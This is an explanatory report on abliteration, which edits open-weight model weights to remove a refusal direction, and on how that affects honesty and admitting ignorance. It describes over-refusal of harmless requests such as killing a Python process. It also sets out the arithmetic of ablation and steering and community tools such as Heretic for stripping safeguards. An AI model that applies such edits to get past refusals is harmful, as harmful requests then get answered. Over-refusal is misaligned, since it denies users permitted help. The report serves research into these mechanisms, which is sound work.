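# Refusal ablation in community-modified open-weight models and its effects on honesty and abstention

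## What are community models, and how do refusing, abstaining and being honest differ?

Abliteration edits a language model so that it largely stops refusing requests. The edit changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine its output. It removes the refusal direction, an internal pattern that captures the average difference between requests the model refuses and requests it answers. Since 2024, volunteers have published thousands of models edited this way. Most people who want these models want fewer refusals, but some makers also describe their models as less likely to make things up. This is surprising, because an edit that removes refusals might just as well make a model less able to say "I don't know".

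### Open weights and chat training

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Journalists and companies often write "open source" instead. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of how much people use such models, treats "open-weight" as the most precise term because it fits any downloadable model, regardless of its licence or how much the developer has disclosed. Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and many Mistral AI models are open-weight. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are not, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not released their weights.

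Training has two broad phases. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue a document but doesn't reliably answer questions, let alone decline them. Chat training teaches it to do both. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a test of whether models know when not to answer, describes the usual sequence. The developer first trains the model on examples of following instructions, then adjusts it towards responses that people prefer and, more recently, adds a round that rewards answers that a program can verify as correct, as in mathematics. According to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), large workforces at the big AI companies teach models which prompts to refuse and how. In this report, "the original model" means the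 chat model that the developer releases.

A company that runs a model on its own machines can put filters around it, monitor how people use it and withdraw it. The company gives up these controls when it publishes the weights. The model's trained tendency to refuse is part of those weights, so anyone who downloads them can change it.

### How third parties alter a released model

People commonly alter released models, often for reasons unrelated to refusals, such as adapting them to a language, a profession or a style of fiction. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) examined downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and found that 21% were of fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further on a chosen set of examples. About 7% more were of models that had been altered two or more times.

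A community model is a version of an original model that a third party has altered and republished. Where the aim was to remove refusals, people usually call the result "uncensored". 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a census of such models, describes three methods:

- **Further training.** The maker trains the model on examples in which it complies, or on ordinary chat data with the refusals filtered out. Some makers publish the change as a small add-on to the original weights, called an adapter.
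- **Merging.** The maker combines the weights of two or more models into one, for instance to join an uncensored model to another that reasons better.
- **Direct weight editing.** The maker changes the weights by calculation, with no new examples for the model to imitate. Abliteration is the main technique of this kind: it deletes the refusal direction from what the weights can produce.

The method used to modify a model matters a good deal for questions about honesty. Further training on new text also gives the model new facts, mannerisms and habits of hedging. If a fine-tuned community model invents more or less than its original, the new data may explain the whole difference. Abliteration on its own adds no text, so comparing an abliterated model with its original comes much closer to isolating the effect of removing refusals.

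In practice these categories overlap. Some makers train a model again after editing it, and others merge abliterated models with something else. A model's published description may not reveal any of this. 10a Labs found no sign of the technique in the descriptions of 21% of the uncensored models it identified. Many people also run a compressed, or quantized, copy, which stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a laptop or a home graphics card. Quantization alters the model further, and the person who does it is usually not the one who removed the refusals.

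### Who makes abliterated models, and why people want them

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for the period from January 2024 to early March 2026 and found 3,471 newly uncensored models, made by various methods, and 8,164 compressed copies. At least 1,055 accounts produced the new models. Of these, 61% published only one, while 22 accounts made 31% of the total. The account huihui-ai, which works mostly on Chinese models, published 192, from which other people made roughly 1,800 compressed copies.

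Production of uncensored models sped up in late 2025, when a program named Heretic automated abliteration. Makers published about 89 new uncensored models a month before its release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. These figures are rough because 10a Labs used GPT-5 to sort the search results and did not check the sorting against human judgement.

WXXI News reported on 31 May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. That is more than 10a Labs' count of new models, even though 10a Labs included all methods, probably because a Hugging Face listing can be a compressed copy as well as a new edit. Both numbers are small compared with the more than 2 million public models that Hugging Face (2026) counted on its site in 2025.

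The number of people who use abliterated models is much harder to establish. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created Heretic, told the Financial Times that models made with it had been downloaded 13 million times (The Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, 2026). This is his own figure, and it counts downloads rather than users, so it may include people who downloaded several versions and kept none. The models run on private computers and don't need an internet connection, so the original developers cannot see what people ask the models.

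People want uncensored models for different reasons. Some users complain that chatbots turn down innocuous requests. Security researchers want models that will imitate attackers. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that rents out access to abliterated models for testing defences, despite objections from critics who expect people to use them for harm. Other people object on principle to a few firms deciding what a model may discuss. Weidmann told NPR, in a report WXXI News carried, that this produced "a stifling intellectual climate". Some users want help with crime. Among 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that relied on uncensored models of any kind, 10a Labs classed 37% as general chatbots, 16% as cybersecurity tools and 16% as document-processing tools. It judged a quarter of all the applications explicitly malicious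 and the rest ambiguous.

Accuracy still matters to most of these users, even though none of these motives is about getting more accurate answers. It matters most clearly to anyone who relies on an uncensored model to summarize many documents.

Many models labeled "uncensored" are also less compliant than the label suggests. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) studied safety-modified models drawn from 8,608 repositories and found, in 10a Labs' summary, that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. That result covers several modification methods, so it does not measure the effect of abliteration alone. But an "uncensored" model may still refuse fairly often, so anyone comparing one with its original has to measure how much refusal the modification removed.

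### Declining and making things up

A chat model can fail to answer for quite different reasons, and people use "refuse" for all of them. A *safety refusal* is declining a request because the model was trained to treat it as harmful or forbidden. An *over-refusal* is a safety refusal of a harmless request. *Epistemic abstention* is declining to answer because the model lacks the knowledge or the question has no determinate answer. A *hallucination* is a false or unsupported statement that the model presents as fact.

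| Request | Response | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for making a nerve agent | "I can't help with that." | Safety refusal |
| How to kill a Python process (programmers' language for stopping a running program) | "I can't help with killing." | Over-refusal |
| Who wrote *The Ferrymen of Ostrava Lane*? (a title invented for this example) | "I don't know." | Epistemic abstention |
| The same question about the same invented novel | A confident name and a year of publication | Hallucination |

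When a model declines the programming question, it almost certainly has the answer but has learned to refuse a request it should accept. An edit that removes the refusal lets the model give that answer. The same may be true of the nerve agent question, to the extent that the model learned the chemistry. But the model has no correct author to name for the invented novel. If an edit stops it from saying "I don't know" and puts no other admission in its place, the user gets a made-up author. An edit that improves a model for someone tired of over-refusals could therefore also make it less reliable, so it matters whether the edit affects abstention at all.

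The wording of a response often doesn't show whether a model is abstaining or refusing. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight, and who asks how much to give without saying what the dog weighs. A model that responds "I can't tell you how much to give her" might be abstaining because the weight is missing, or refusing to give medical advice. Only a follow-up would show which, because a model that was abstaining should calculate the dose once the owner supplies the weight.

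Kirichenko and colleagues keep abstention apart from refusals on grounds of policy, safety or copyright. Their definition of abstention is a generous one. It counts any response that holds back from a direct answer, including one that expresses uncertainty or answers only part of the question. They list six situations that call for it:

- nobody knows the answer;
- the question rests on a false premise, as the one about the invented novel does;
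- the answer may have changed since the model's training;
- the answer depends on personal viewpoint;
- the background the user supplies lacks a necessary detail;
- the user's intention is unclear.

Of the six categories, only the possibility of a change since training concerns a limit of the model's own knowledge. The other five concern the question or the state of human knowledge. A question about a real but obscure novel, which a librarian could answer and the model cannot, fits none of the six well, although most people have such questions in mind when they ask whether a model admits ignorance. A model might do well on questions that test the limits of its own knowledge and badly on the others, or the reverse, so a single score for "abstention" needs careful interpretation.

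### Truthfulness and honesty

*Truthfulness* is the extent to which a model's statements are true, which anyone with a reliable reference can check. *Honesty* is the extent to which its statements match what it internally represents as true, including how uncertain that representation is. Honesty is harder to check because it requires knowing what the model represents internally. This definition does not require a model to have beliefs in the human sense. Researchers can often train a simple classifier to label statements true or false from a model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes for each token, and these labels can disagree with what the model writes.

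An answer can be truthful without being honest, or the reverse. Suppose a user asks who wrote a real but obscure novel, and the model's internal state favours three candidates about equally. If the model names one without expressing doubt and happens to be right, its answer is truthful but not honest, because it conceals the model's uncertainty. Now suppose a model's training text repeatedly said that the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. If the model represents this as true and says so when asked, its answer is honest but false. A test that only marks answers right or wrong would pass the first answer and fail the second, so it doesn't measure honesty.

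Whether a safety refusal is dishonest depends on how the model phrases it. "I won't explain that" makes no claim about the subject, so it can't be false about it. But a model can also refuse by writing "I have no information about that" when it has detailed information on the topic. Removing this dishonest kind of refusal would make the model more honest in that respect, even if the same edit made it less likely to say when it really lacks information. A claim that an abliterated model is "more honest" can therefore be true for one kind of question and false for another.

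Genuine admissions of ignorance also depend a good deal on chat training. Kirichenko and colleagues tested an open series of models, Tülu 3, at successive stages of training, starting from a pre-trained version of Llama 3.1. Overall, the training made the models abstain on more of the questions that called for it, though not when the user's background information was incomplete. The last stage, which used automatically verified rewards, undid part of the gain. In a separate comparison, two models with additional training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than their counterparts without it. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and the changes came from training, whereas abliteration edits the weights directly. Still, training meant to improve reasoning unintentionally weakened abstention, so it is unsafe to assume that an edit aimed at refusals leaves abstention unchanged.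 If training taught a model to decline for several reasons, removing one of them could disturb the others.

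## What does ablating a refusal direction do inside a model?

Ablating a refusal direction removes the component along that direction from the numbers a model computes as it processes text. This can also weaken or strengthen anything else the model encodes partly along the same direction. The size of that side effect depends on how much the other feature's direction overlaps with the refusal direction and how large the removed component was.

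### Activations, directions and overlap

A language model processes text in layers, often several dozen. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, called the activation, and each layer reads this list and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model converts the resulting list into probabilities for the next token. In the Qwen 2.5 models studied in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025), the list ranges from 1,536 numbers in a small model to 5,120 in a larger one.

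A list of numbers can describe a position. On a map, (3, 4) might mean 3 km east and 4 km north of a starting point. A direction is a list of the same kind, scaled so that the position it describes is at distance 1 from the starting point. The component of an activation *a* along a direction *r*, or the "reading" along *r*, is how far *a* extends in that direction. It is written *a·r* and calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the products. On the map, due east is (1, 0), so the reading of (3, 4) along due east is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3.

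Researchers usually find a refusal direction by averaging the model's activations over requests it refuses, then subtracting its average activations over requests it answers. Averaging cancels much of the variation within each group, so the result reflects how the two groups differ.

That difference may include more than refusal. If the refused requests are mostly about weapons and the answered ones mostly about cooking, the direction will partly separate weapons from cooking. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reviews an attempt to avoid this by comparing harmful and harmless requests on the same topics. The attempt produced no direction that controlled refusal, which suggests that the usual direction may depend partly on differences in subject matter.

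Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. For directions of length 1, it equals the reading of one along the other. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, −1 means they are opposite, and 0 means they are orthogonal (at right angles). With thousands of numbers per activation, two directions picked at random are almost always close to orthogonal, so a cosine of about 0.2, positive or negative, is well beyond chance. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for example, the refusal directions of a Llama and a Qwen model had cosines within 0.05 of zero with random directions, but −0.18 and −0.28 with a direction for a particular persona.

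### The single-direction finding

The idea behind abliteration comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In 13 chat models, they found that adding the refusal direction to activations on harmless requests made the models refuse them, while ablating it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful ones. These interventions showed that the models' behaviour depended on the difference between the two averages. Finding the difference alone would have shown only that refused and answered requests look different inside the model.

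Wollschläger and colleagues later repeated the ablation on seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. On a standard set of harmful requests, an automatic judge scored the original models below 10% for harmful answers and the ablated models between 53% and 80%. So one direction accounted for much of the refusal in every model, but considerably less in some than in others.

Removing any direction might reduce refusals simply by damaging the model, so *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) also tested random directions. Removing up to ten of them did not change how often two Qwen 3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, refused. But in the smallest model tested, with 1.7 billion parameters, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 22% to 45%. Some of the loss of refusal in very small models may therefore come from general damage.

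A model builds its activations by addition, so if none of the terms it adds has a component along *r*, the total has none either. Abliteration makes the ablation permanent by changing the weights that produce these terms so that they no longer have that component. The arithmetic below assumes a complete ablation, although many editors remove only part of the component or edit only some layers.

### Ablation and steering

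Ablation replaces an activation *a* with

*a* − (*a·r*)*r*

It measures how much of *r* the activation contains and takes away exactly that amount. Steering replaces *a* with

*a* + *m r*

where *m* is a fixed number chosen in advance, positive to add the direction and negative to subtract it. Steering takes no account of how much of *r* was already there. If *a·r* = 5, ablation leaves 0, while subtracting 16 leaves −11.

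The two operations can give the same result only by coincidence, when the fixed amount happens to match the component present. Here is what each does to four different activations:

| Reading along *r* before | After ablation | After subtracting 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −16 |
| 5 | 0 | −11 |
| 10 | 0 | −6 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 |

Ablation gives every activation the same component along the refusal direction. Steering shifts that component by the same amount in every activation, which preserves the differences between them but may push it to values that the model rarely or never produces by itself. Arditi and colleagues steered at a single layer, so later layers could write more of the direction, but they ablated at every layer so that the direction could not return.

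This difference matters for the evidence on honesty because researchers often study a direction by steering a model along it. Steering can show that a direction can produce a behaviour, but not that ablating the direction would remove it. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tried both on directions for 11 kinds of refusal in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. Steering along any of them made the models refuse more in much the same way, whereas ablating them had quite different effects.

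### How a small overlap can have a large effect

Suppose that a model encodes some other property along a direction *t*. This might be how uncertain an answer is, or how formal it should sound. If *t* has cosine 0.19 with the refusal direction, then removing the component along *r* also removes a little of whatever the activation has along *t*. The new reading along *t* is

*a·t* − 0.19 (*a·r*)

If the activation's reading along *r* is 10, ablation lowers its reading along *t* by 1.9, from 3.0 to 1.1. A cosine of 0.19 is close to orthogonal, but the reading along *t* still falls by almost two-thirds because the reading along *r* was large. If the reading along *r* had been only 1, the same overlap would have lowered the 3.0 to 2.81, which might make no difference.

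A negative cosine has the opposite effect. The persona direction in the Qwen model has a cosine of −0.28 with *r*, so ablating a component of 10 along *r* would raise the reading along the persona direction by 2.8. Ablating refusal can therefore amplify or weaken another property.

Steering has the same side effect on every request, because subtracting 16 along *r* lowers the reading along *t* by 16 × 0.19 = 3.04 for every activation, even those with no refusal component. But ablation's side effects are largest on requests that produced a large component along *r*, which will often be the ones the model was about to refuse.

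Changing a reading may not change behaviour, because later layers may not use that reading, or may use it only when it crosses some threshold. But overlaps of this size can accompany changes in behaviour. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B, a direction for abstaining on ambiguous questions had a cosine of 0.16 with one for abstaining on questions beyond the model's knowledge. Subtracting the first direction also made the model abstain less often on the second kind of question. The cosine alone may not explain this, since later layers could have spread the effect.

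Tests have found that ablation has both precise and unintended effects. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. Ablating the refusal direction left the probability of the correct letter essentially unchanged, but it reduced signs of refusal when the model had to answer similar questions in its own words. At least on these questions, ablation didn't noticeably damage the knowledge needed to choose an answer.

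*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared original models from two families with versions abliterated by huihui-ai, a prolific Hugging Face account, on a decision task that gave them nothing to refuse. The original models never refused in 10,800 decisions, yet the abliterated versions in both families made more optimistic decisions. Expressed confidence rose in one family and fell in the other, which the study attributes to differences between the original models. This pattern would occur if the refusal and confidence directions overlapped positively in one family and negatively in the other, but confirming that explanation would require measuring the cosines between them.

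### Zero is not always neutral

Ablation sets the reading along *r* to zero, which would be harmless for ordinary requests if their reading were already near zero. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) points out that there is no general reason to expect this, because the refusal direction is the difference between two averages, and that difference doesn't determine where either average lies. For example, if refused requests average 14 along *r* and answered requests average 4, the difference is 10, but ablation still moves answered requests from their normal reading of 4 to 0.

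In that case, ablation moves refused requests well past the level of harmless ones. It also moves the harmless ones, by 4 on average. With the overlap of 0.19 from the earlier example, a typical harmless request loses 0.76 along *t*. This matters for epistemic abstention because a question about an obscure novel is a harmless request. If ablation makes a model less likely to admit ignorance about the novel, a shift like this could be one cause.

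Marshall and colleagues proposed a correction that sets the reading to the average for answered requests (4 in this example) instead of to zero, then adds a chosen amount of the refusal direction. Ablation and steering are both special cases of their formula. They tested the method on ten models. In one, a version of RWKV, plain ablation produced strings of meaningless characters, while the corrected method produced coherent text. RWKV is a recurrent network, unlike most open-weight chat models, and plain ablation had worked on many of those, so such a severe failure of the assumption about zero isn't typical.

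Some later abliteration methods handle the offset differently, by first removing the part of the refusal direction that lies along the average harmless activation. Two community models labeled "abliterated" may therefore have had different amounts removed on ordinary requests. Young notes that the evidence for such refinements comes mainly from blog posts.

### More than one refusal direction

Wollschläger and colleagues questioned whether refusal depends on a single direction. They used a computer search to find directions that controlled refusal, instead of subtracting averages. Adding a direction had to make the model refuse, and ablating it had to make the model comply while leaving its responses to harmless requests nearly unchanged. They measured this change by KL divergence, which is a measure of how far the edited model's output probabilities are from the original's.

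Wollschläger and colleagues' search found whole regions of directions that worked, which they describe as cones. A cone contains every direction that can be made by mixing several arrows, all at right angles to one another, in positive amounts. They found cones built from up to five arrows in all the models they tested, although more of the directions performed poorly as the number of arrows grew. Larger Qwen 2.5 models supported bigger cones than smaller ones, perhaps because activations with more dimensions leave room for more distinct directions.

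Ablating *r* can change the reading along an orthogonal direction *t* in later layers. By the overlap formula, if *t* has cosine 0 with *r*, the reading along *t* stays the same, but only at the point where the ablation happens. Suppose a later layer writes something along *t* only when the reading along *r* is above a threshold. With *r* ablated, the reading never reaches that threshold, so the layer never writes along *t*.

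Wollschläger and colleagues took the refusal direction from the difference of averages and searched for another refusal direction at right angles to it. They then ran 128 harmful requests through the model, ablating one direction at a time, and found that ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. A cosine of zero between refusal and some honesty-related direction would therefore be only weak evidence that abliteration does not affect honesty.

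They proposed a stricter test, called representational independence. Two directions pass if ablating either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer examined. Several refusal directions nearly passed. Ablating each one alone was usually less effective than ablating the difference-of-averages direction, but their effects added up. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, ablating four or more together removed more refusal than ablating the difference-of-averages direction.

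These results are compatible with the 2024 finding that ablating one direction can remove much of a model's refusal. Removing one necessary part can disable a mechanism that has several parts. As Young observes, finding several refusal directions does not show that an editor has to remove several. The cones may understate the variety of refusal mechanisms, because Wollschläger and colleagues trained all their directions towards the same target responses, which they generated with the help of the original difference-of-averages direction.

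The choice of direction does affect the side effects, however. Ablation mostly changed scores on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics by a point or two, but it lowered TruthfulQA scores in all seven models. The drop was smaller when Wollschläger and colleagues used the direction they had found by searching. Since two directions can remove similar amounts of refusal but do different amounts of damage elsewhere, the side effects of one abliterated model are not a reliable guide to those of another.

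### Removing only mistaken refusals

In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove over-refusals, such as refusing a question about killing a Python process, while keeping refusals of harmful requests.

They first looked for an over-refusal direction by comparing harmless requests that the model mistakenly refused with ordinary harmless requests. Ablating this direction also removed many proper refusals, because the two directions overlapped. They then subtracted from the over-refusal direction the part it shared with the direction for proper refusals and ablated only what was left. In Llama 2 7B, the results were:

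| Direction ablated | Harmful requests answered | Harmless but alarming requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 14.8% |
| Proper refusal | 93.0% | 100% |
| Over-refusal, as first measured | 46.1% | 100% |
| Over-refusal, with the overlap removed | 3.1% | 65.6% |

A response counts as an answer here unless it opens with a stock refusal phrase, so these figures don't measure how useful the answers were. The last two rows still differ greatly. Removing the overlap preserved almost all the proper refusals but also left about 40% of the mistaken ones in place.

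The method worked less well on some other models. Llama 2 70B answered 30.5% of the harmless but alarming requests, up from 4.7%. Across the five models tested, compliance with harmful requests stayed at about 6% or below, and scores on a broad test of academic knowledge fell by less than one point.

Wang and colleagues could also leave some of the overlap in the ablated direction, which made the model less cautious about borderline requests. In their example, a cook asks how to cut the heads off some fish. With the overlap fully removed, the model refused, partly on the ground that fish deserve respect. At an intermediate setting, it agreed to help but warned that beheading a fish could harm the fish's health. With more of the overlap left in, it gave ordinary instructions. The intermediate response is a single example, but it shows that weakening a refusal can produce a false statement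 where the original model would have declined.

Most abliteration targets refusal in general, without trying to separate mistaken refusals from proper ones. In principle, an editor could protect epistemic abstention the way Wang and colleagues protected proper refusals, by measuring a direction for it and removing the overlap with the refusal direction before ablating. That would work only if admitting ignorance has its own measurable direction and later layers do not make it depend on the refusal direction.

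## Do "I won't" and "I don't know" share an internal mechanism?

Safety refusal and epistemic abstention probably share part of an internal mechanism. They seem to start from different internal signals, but in several open-weight models those signals appear to feed some of the same later steps. Estimates of how much they share vary widely, partly because the unanswerable questions that researchers compare with harmful requests differ greatly between studies.

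### Two hypotheses and what they predict

A chat model may have a general mechanism for declining that several things can trigger, such as a dangerous request or an unfamiliar name. Or it may have separate mechanisms that produce similar wording because chat training taught it to apologize in both situations.

If refusals and admissions of ignorance share a mechanism, ablating the refusal direction so that a model stops refusing dangerous requests should also stop it from admitting ignorance. A user who asks about the invented novel *The Ferrymen of Ostrava Lane* should then get a made-up author more often. If the mechanisms are separate, the model should admit ignorance about as often as before, apart from side effects of the ablation.

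"I won't" and "I don't know" may also have separate triggers that feed a shared later step. The effect of ablating the refusal direction would then depend on whether that direction captures the harmfulness of the request, the model being about to decline, or both.

| Mechanism | Safety refusals after ablation | "I don't know" after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| One general mechanism | Much rarer | Much rarer |
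| Separate mechanisms | Much rarer | About as common, apart from side effects |
| Separate triggers, shared later step | Much rarer | Rarer if the ablated direction includes the shared step |

A model that admits ignorance less often does not necessarily give more false answers. When asked about a nonexistent novel, it could stop apologizing and still state that no such novel exists.

### Declining as the default

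The most detailed account of how a model comes to say "I don't know" is a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by researchers at Anthropic, the model's developer. They broke the model's activations down into features, internal patterns that each become active for a recognizable kind of text, and traced how features strengthened or suppressed one another on particular prompts.

When researchers asked a model which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. A group of "can't answer" features drove this reply. These features seemed to become active whenever a prompt showed a user addressing an assistant, whatever the user asked, and features for unfamiliar names strengthened them. When the researchers asked about Michael Jordan instead, features for familiar people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the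 model replied "Basketball". On this account, the model declines by default, and familiarity with the subject overrides that default.

The account also explains some hallucinations. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. Several of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar, even though the model had no correct title to give. For a less famous researcher, those features stayed inactive and the model answered that it couldn't confidently name a paper.

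The researchers then changed the features directly to test how this affected the responses. Strengthening the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport. Weakening them on the Jordan question sometimes produced words that suggested uncertainty, and weakening them substantially on the Karpathy question made the model decline. However, activating the unfamiliar-name features did not stop the model from answering about Jordan. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, so the circuit is probably only part of the explanation.

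Safety refusals and "I don't know" responses have different triggers in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model was asked to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, a mixture that gives off toxic gas, features for particular dangers activated more general features for harmful requests, which led the model to apologize and refuse. The experiments did not establish whether the two kinds of declining share their later steps.

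If refusing and admitting ignorance share a mechanism, abliteration could weaken the model's default of declining and lead it to guess, much as it did in the misfire on the Karpathy question. Nobody outside Anthropic can test this on Claude, but other researchers have found similar features for familiar and unfamiliar names in Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model, and have shown that intervening on them changes its behaviour.

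### Matching the two kinds of refusal

Differences in subject matter, which can distort any refusal direction, are a particular problem when researchers compare dangerous requests with obscure trivia questions.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, dealt with this by writing prompts in sets of four with almost the same wording. In one set, every prompt asks how to find a phone number:

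| Whose phone number | Expected response |
|---|---|
| A character in an invented novel | Decline, because there is no such number |
| A named resident of the user's apartment building | Decline, because the number is private |
| The Library of Congress | Answer |
| The apartment building's management office | Answer |

They used three original models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B) and a version of each that they had further trained to decline both on safety grounds and for lack of knowledge. They kept only the 213 sets of four prompts for which all six models declined the first two prompts and answered the other two. They subtracted the average activations on the Library of Congress prompts from those on the invented-character prompts to get a direction for declining for lack of knowledge. They used the other two types of prompt to get a direction for declining on safety grounds.

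The two directions overlapped very strongly, with a cosine between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models at the layer where they agreed best. For two newer models, the cosine was 0.72 in Gemma 3 12B and 0.78 in Qwen3.5 9B.

Ablating the safety direction at that layer would remove part of the average signal for declining due to lack of knowledge. By the overlap formula, the share removed is the square of the cosine, which is 49% for a cosine of 0.70 and 62% for 0.79. How much less often the model would admit ignorance depends on how later layers use the remaining signal.

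Son and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish declined prompts from answered ones. A probe trained only on the safety prompts correctly classified 80–86% of the knowledge prompts, but a probe trained on the knowledge prompts correctly classified only 58–63% of the safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%. They take this to mean that safety refusal depends mostly on a signal shared by both kinds of refusal, while declining through lack of knowledge depends more on signals specific to it.

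The difference between the two grounds became pronounced only in the last layers. There, the part common to both directions made words such as "sorry" and "regret" more likely. The knowledge direction favoured words such as "presently", whereas the safety direction favoured words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues call this "commit-then-specify" because the model first commits to declining and then specifies why.

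If that description holds generally, abliteration puts "I don't know" at considerable risk. But the choice of prompts may have inflated the overlap. Son and colleagues took their topics from areas where refusals are common, including personal data, forged documents and malware. In the phone number example, the unanswerable prompt is about an invented person, while the matching answerable prompt is about a public institution. A model might decline the first partly because the request is for an individual's phone number, which would mix some safety refusal into the "knowledge" direction. This would also help explain why the safety probe did so well on the knowledge prompts. Human reviewers checked a sample of 75 sets and found the intended grounds clear, but their judgement can't establish which ground led the models to refuse.

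Son and colleagues found a similar overlap, 0.76, when they tested Qwen3.5 9B on 125 examples based on XSTest. XSTest measures over-refusal using unsafe requests and harmless ones that resemble them, so this result doesn't remove the doubt about sensitive topics. Their results also leave out the questions on which models hallucinate, because they kept only prompts that every model declined.

They also did not ablate either direction. They only added the directions to activations on harmless prompts, which made the further-trained models decline more often. The effect was strong in Llama and weak in Gemma. This confirms that both directions can produce refusals, but not that refusals depend on them.

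### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues, whose comparison of steering and ablation is discussed earlier, tested 11 categories of request. These include several kinds of harmful request, as well as requests that are incomplete, have no determinate answer, or ask for something the model cannot do (such as transcribing a recording), and questions that treat the model as a human being. They used Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and an early 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model.

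The directions for these categories were often far apart. In Gemma, a general safety direction had the following cosines with some of the others:

| Category | Cosine with the general safety direction |
|---|---|
| Help with crime | 0.73 |
| Hate speech | 0.70 |
| No determinate answer | 0.31 |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 0.30 |
| Treats the model as human | 0.23 |
| Incomplete request | 0.13 |

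Random variation in the sampled prompts doesn't explain these gaps, because directions computed from different samples of the same category had average cosine similarities of 0.97 to 0.99.

These figures look hard to reconcile with the 0.70–0.79 that Son and colleagues found. The difference may come partly from the sources of the prompts. Joad and colleagues also computed a second safety direction, using harmful requests from the same collection as their incomplete and indeterminate requests. Its cosine with the indeterminate direction was 0.72, compared with 0.31 for the general safety direction. Both safety directions come from harmful requests, so much of that gap probably reflects differences between the collections. A cosine between "refusal" and "abstention" therefore depends partly on the prompts, and a single figure for a model is hard to interpret unless we know how the researchers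 chose them.

Despite these differences, steering along the directions had similar effects. Joad and colleagues used a test set on which the original models refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. With strong steering along any of the 11 directions, Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and at least 93% of the harmless ones. No direction made Gemma better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. The results for Llama and Qwen were much the same, except that steering along the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect on Llama and almost none on Qwen.

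Some of this similarity is unavoidable, because the directions' effects can't differ much when the model refuses almost everything. The differences were clearer with weaker steering. At one intermediate strength, the direction for incomplete requests made Gemma refuse 47% of harmless prompts, while the direction for help with crime made it refuse all of them.

The directions had a clearer effect on the reasons given for refusing. Joad and colleagues took 25 harmful prompts for each direction and used another language model to classify Gemma's refusals. With steering along the direction for questions that treat the model as human, the refusals always cited the model's own limitations, such as having no body. With steering along the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of the responses treated the harmful prompt as unclear. The results for Llama and Qwen were less consistent. At least in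 Gemma, steering could produce a claim not to understand a clear request, so such a claim is weak evidence of what the model can or can't represent.

To find out why such different directions had such similar effects, Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into features. For each category in Gemma, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on answered ones. Any two categories shared between 731 and 977 of their top 1,000 features, compared with about 60 for random lists. Some of this overlap may come from using the same pool of harmless prompts for most categories, but it is far larger than chance would produce. Different directions can evidently be different mixtures of largely the same features.

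The ablation results bear most directly on what abliteration does. Joad and colleagues ablated a safety direction in Gemma and retested the model on prompts it had originally declined. Of these, it refused none of the requests for help with crime or hate speech, but it still declined 45% of the requests with no determinate answer, 34% of the incomplete ones, 45% of those beyond its abilities, and 45% of those that treated it as human.

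A second test used a larger pool of prompts that each model had originally declined, and again a direction computed from safety prompts:

| Model | Safety and content refusals removed | Other refusals removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96% | 25% |
| Qwen 7B | 92% | 76% |
| Qwen 1.8B | 97% | 60% |

These results don't fit either simple hypothesis. If "I won't" and "I don't know" had entirely separate mechanisms, the figures in the last column should be near zero, and if they shared a single mechanism, those figures should be close to the ones in the middle column. The results also vary considerably between models and, for Gemma, between the two tests.

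Geometric overlap alone probably doesn't explain the loss of other refusals. In the same table, the highest cosine between Gemma's general safety direction and the four non-safety categories is 0.31, which implies a direct loss of about 10% of the signal. A cosine of 0.13 implies a loss of less than 2%. Yet at least a quarter of Gemma's non-safety refusals disappeared in one test and more than half in the other. A 10% loss of signal could remove some borderline refusals, but a shared later step seems a more likely explanation for losses this large.

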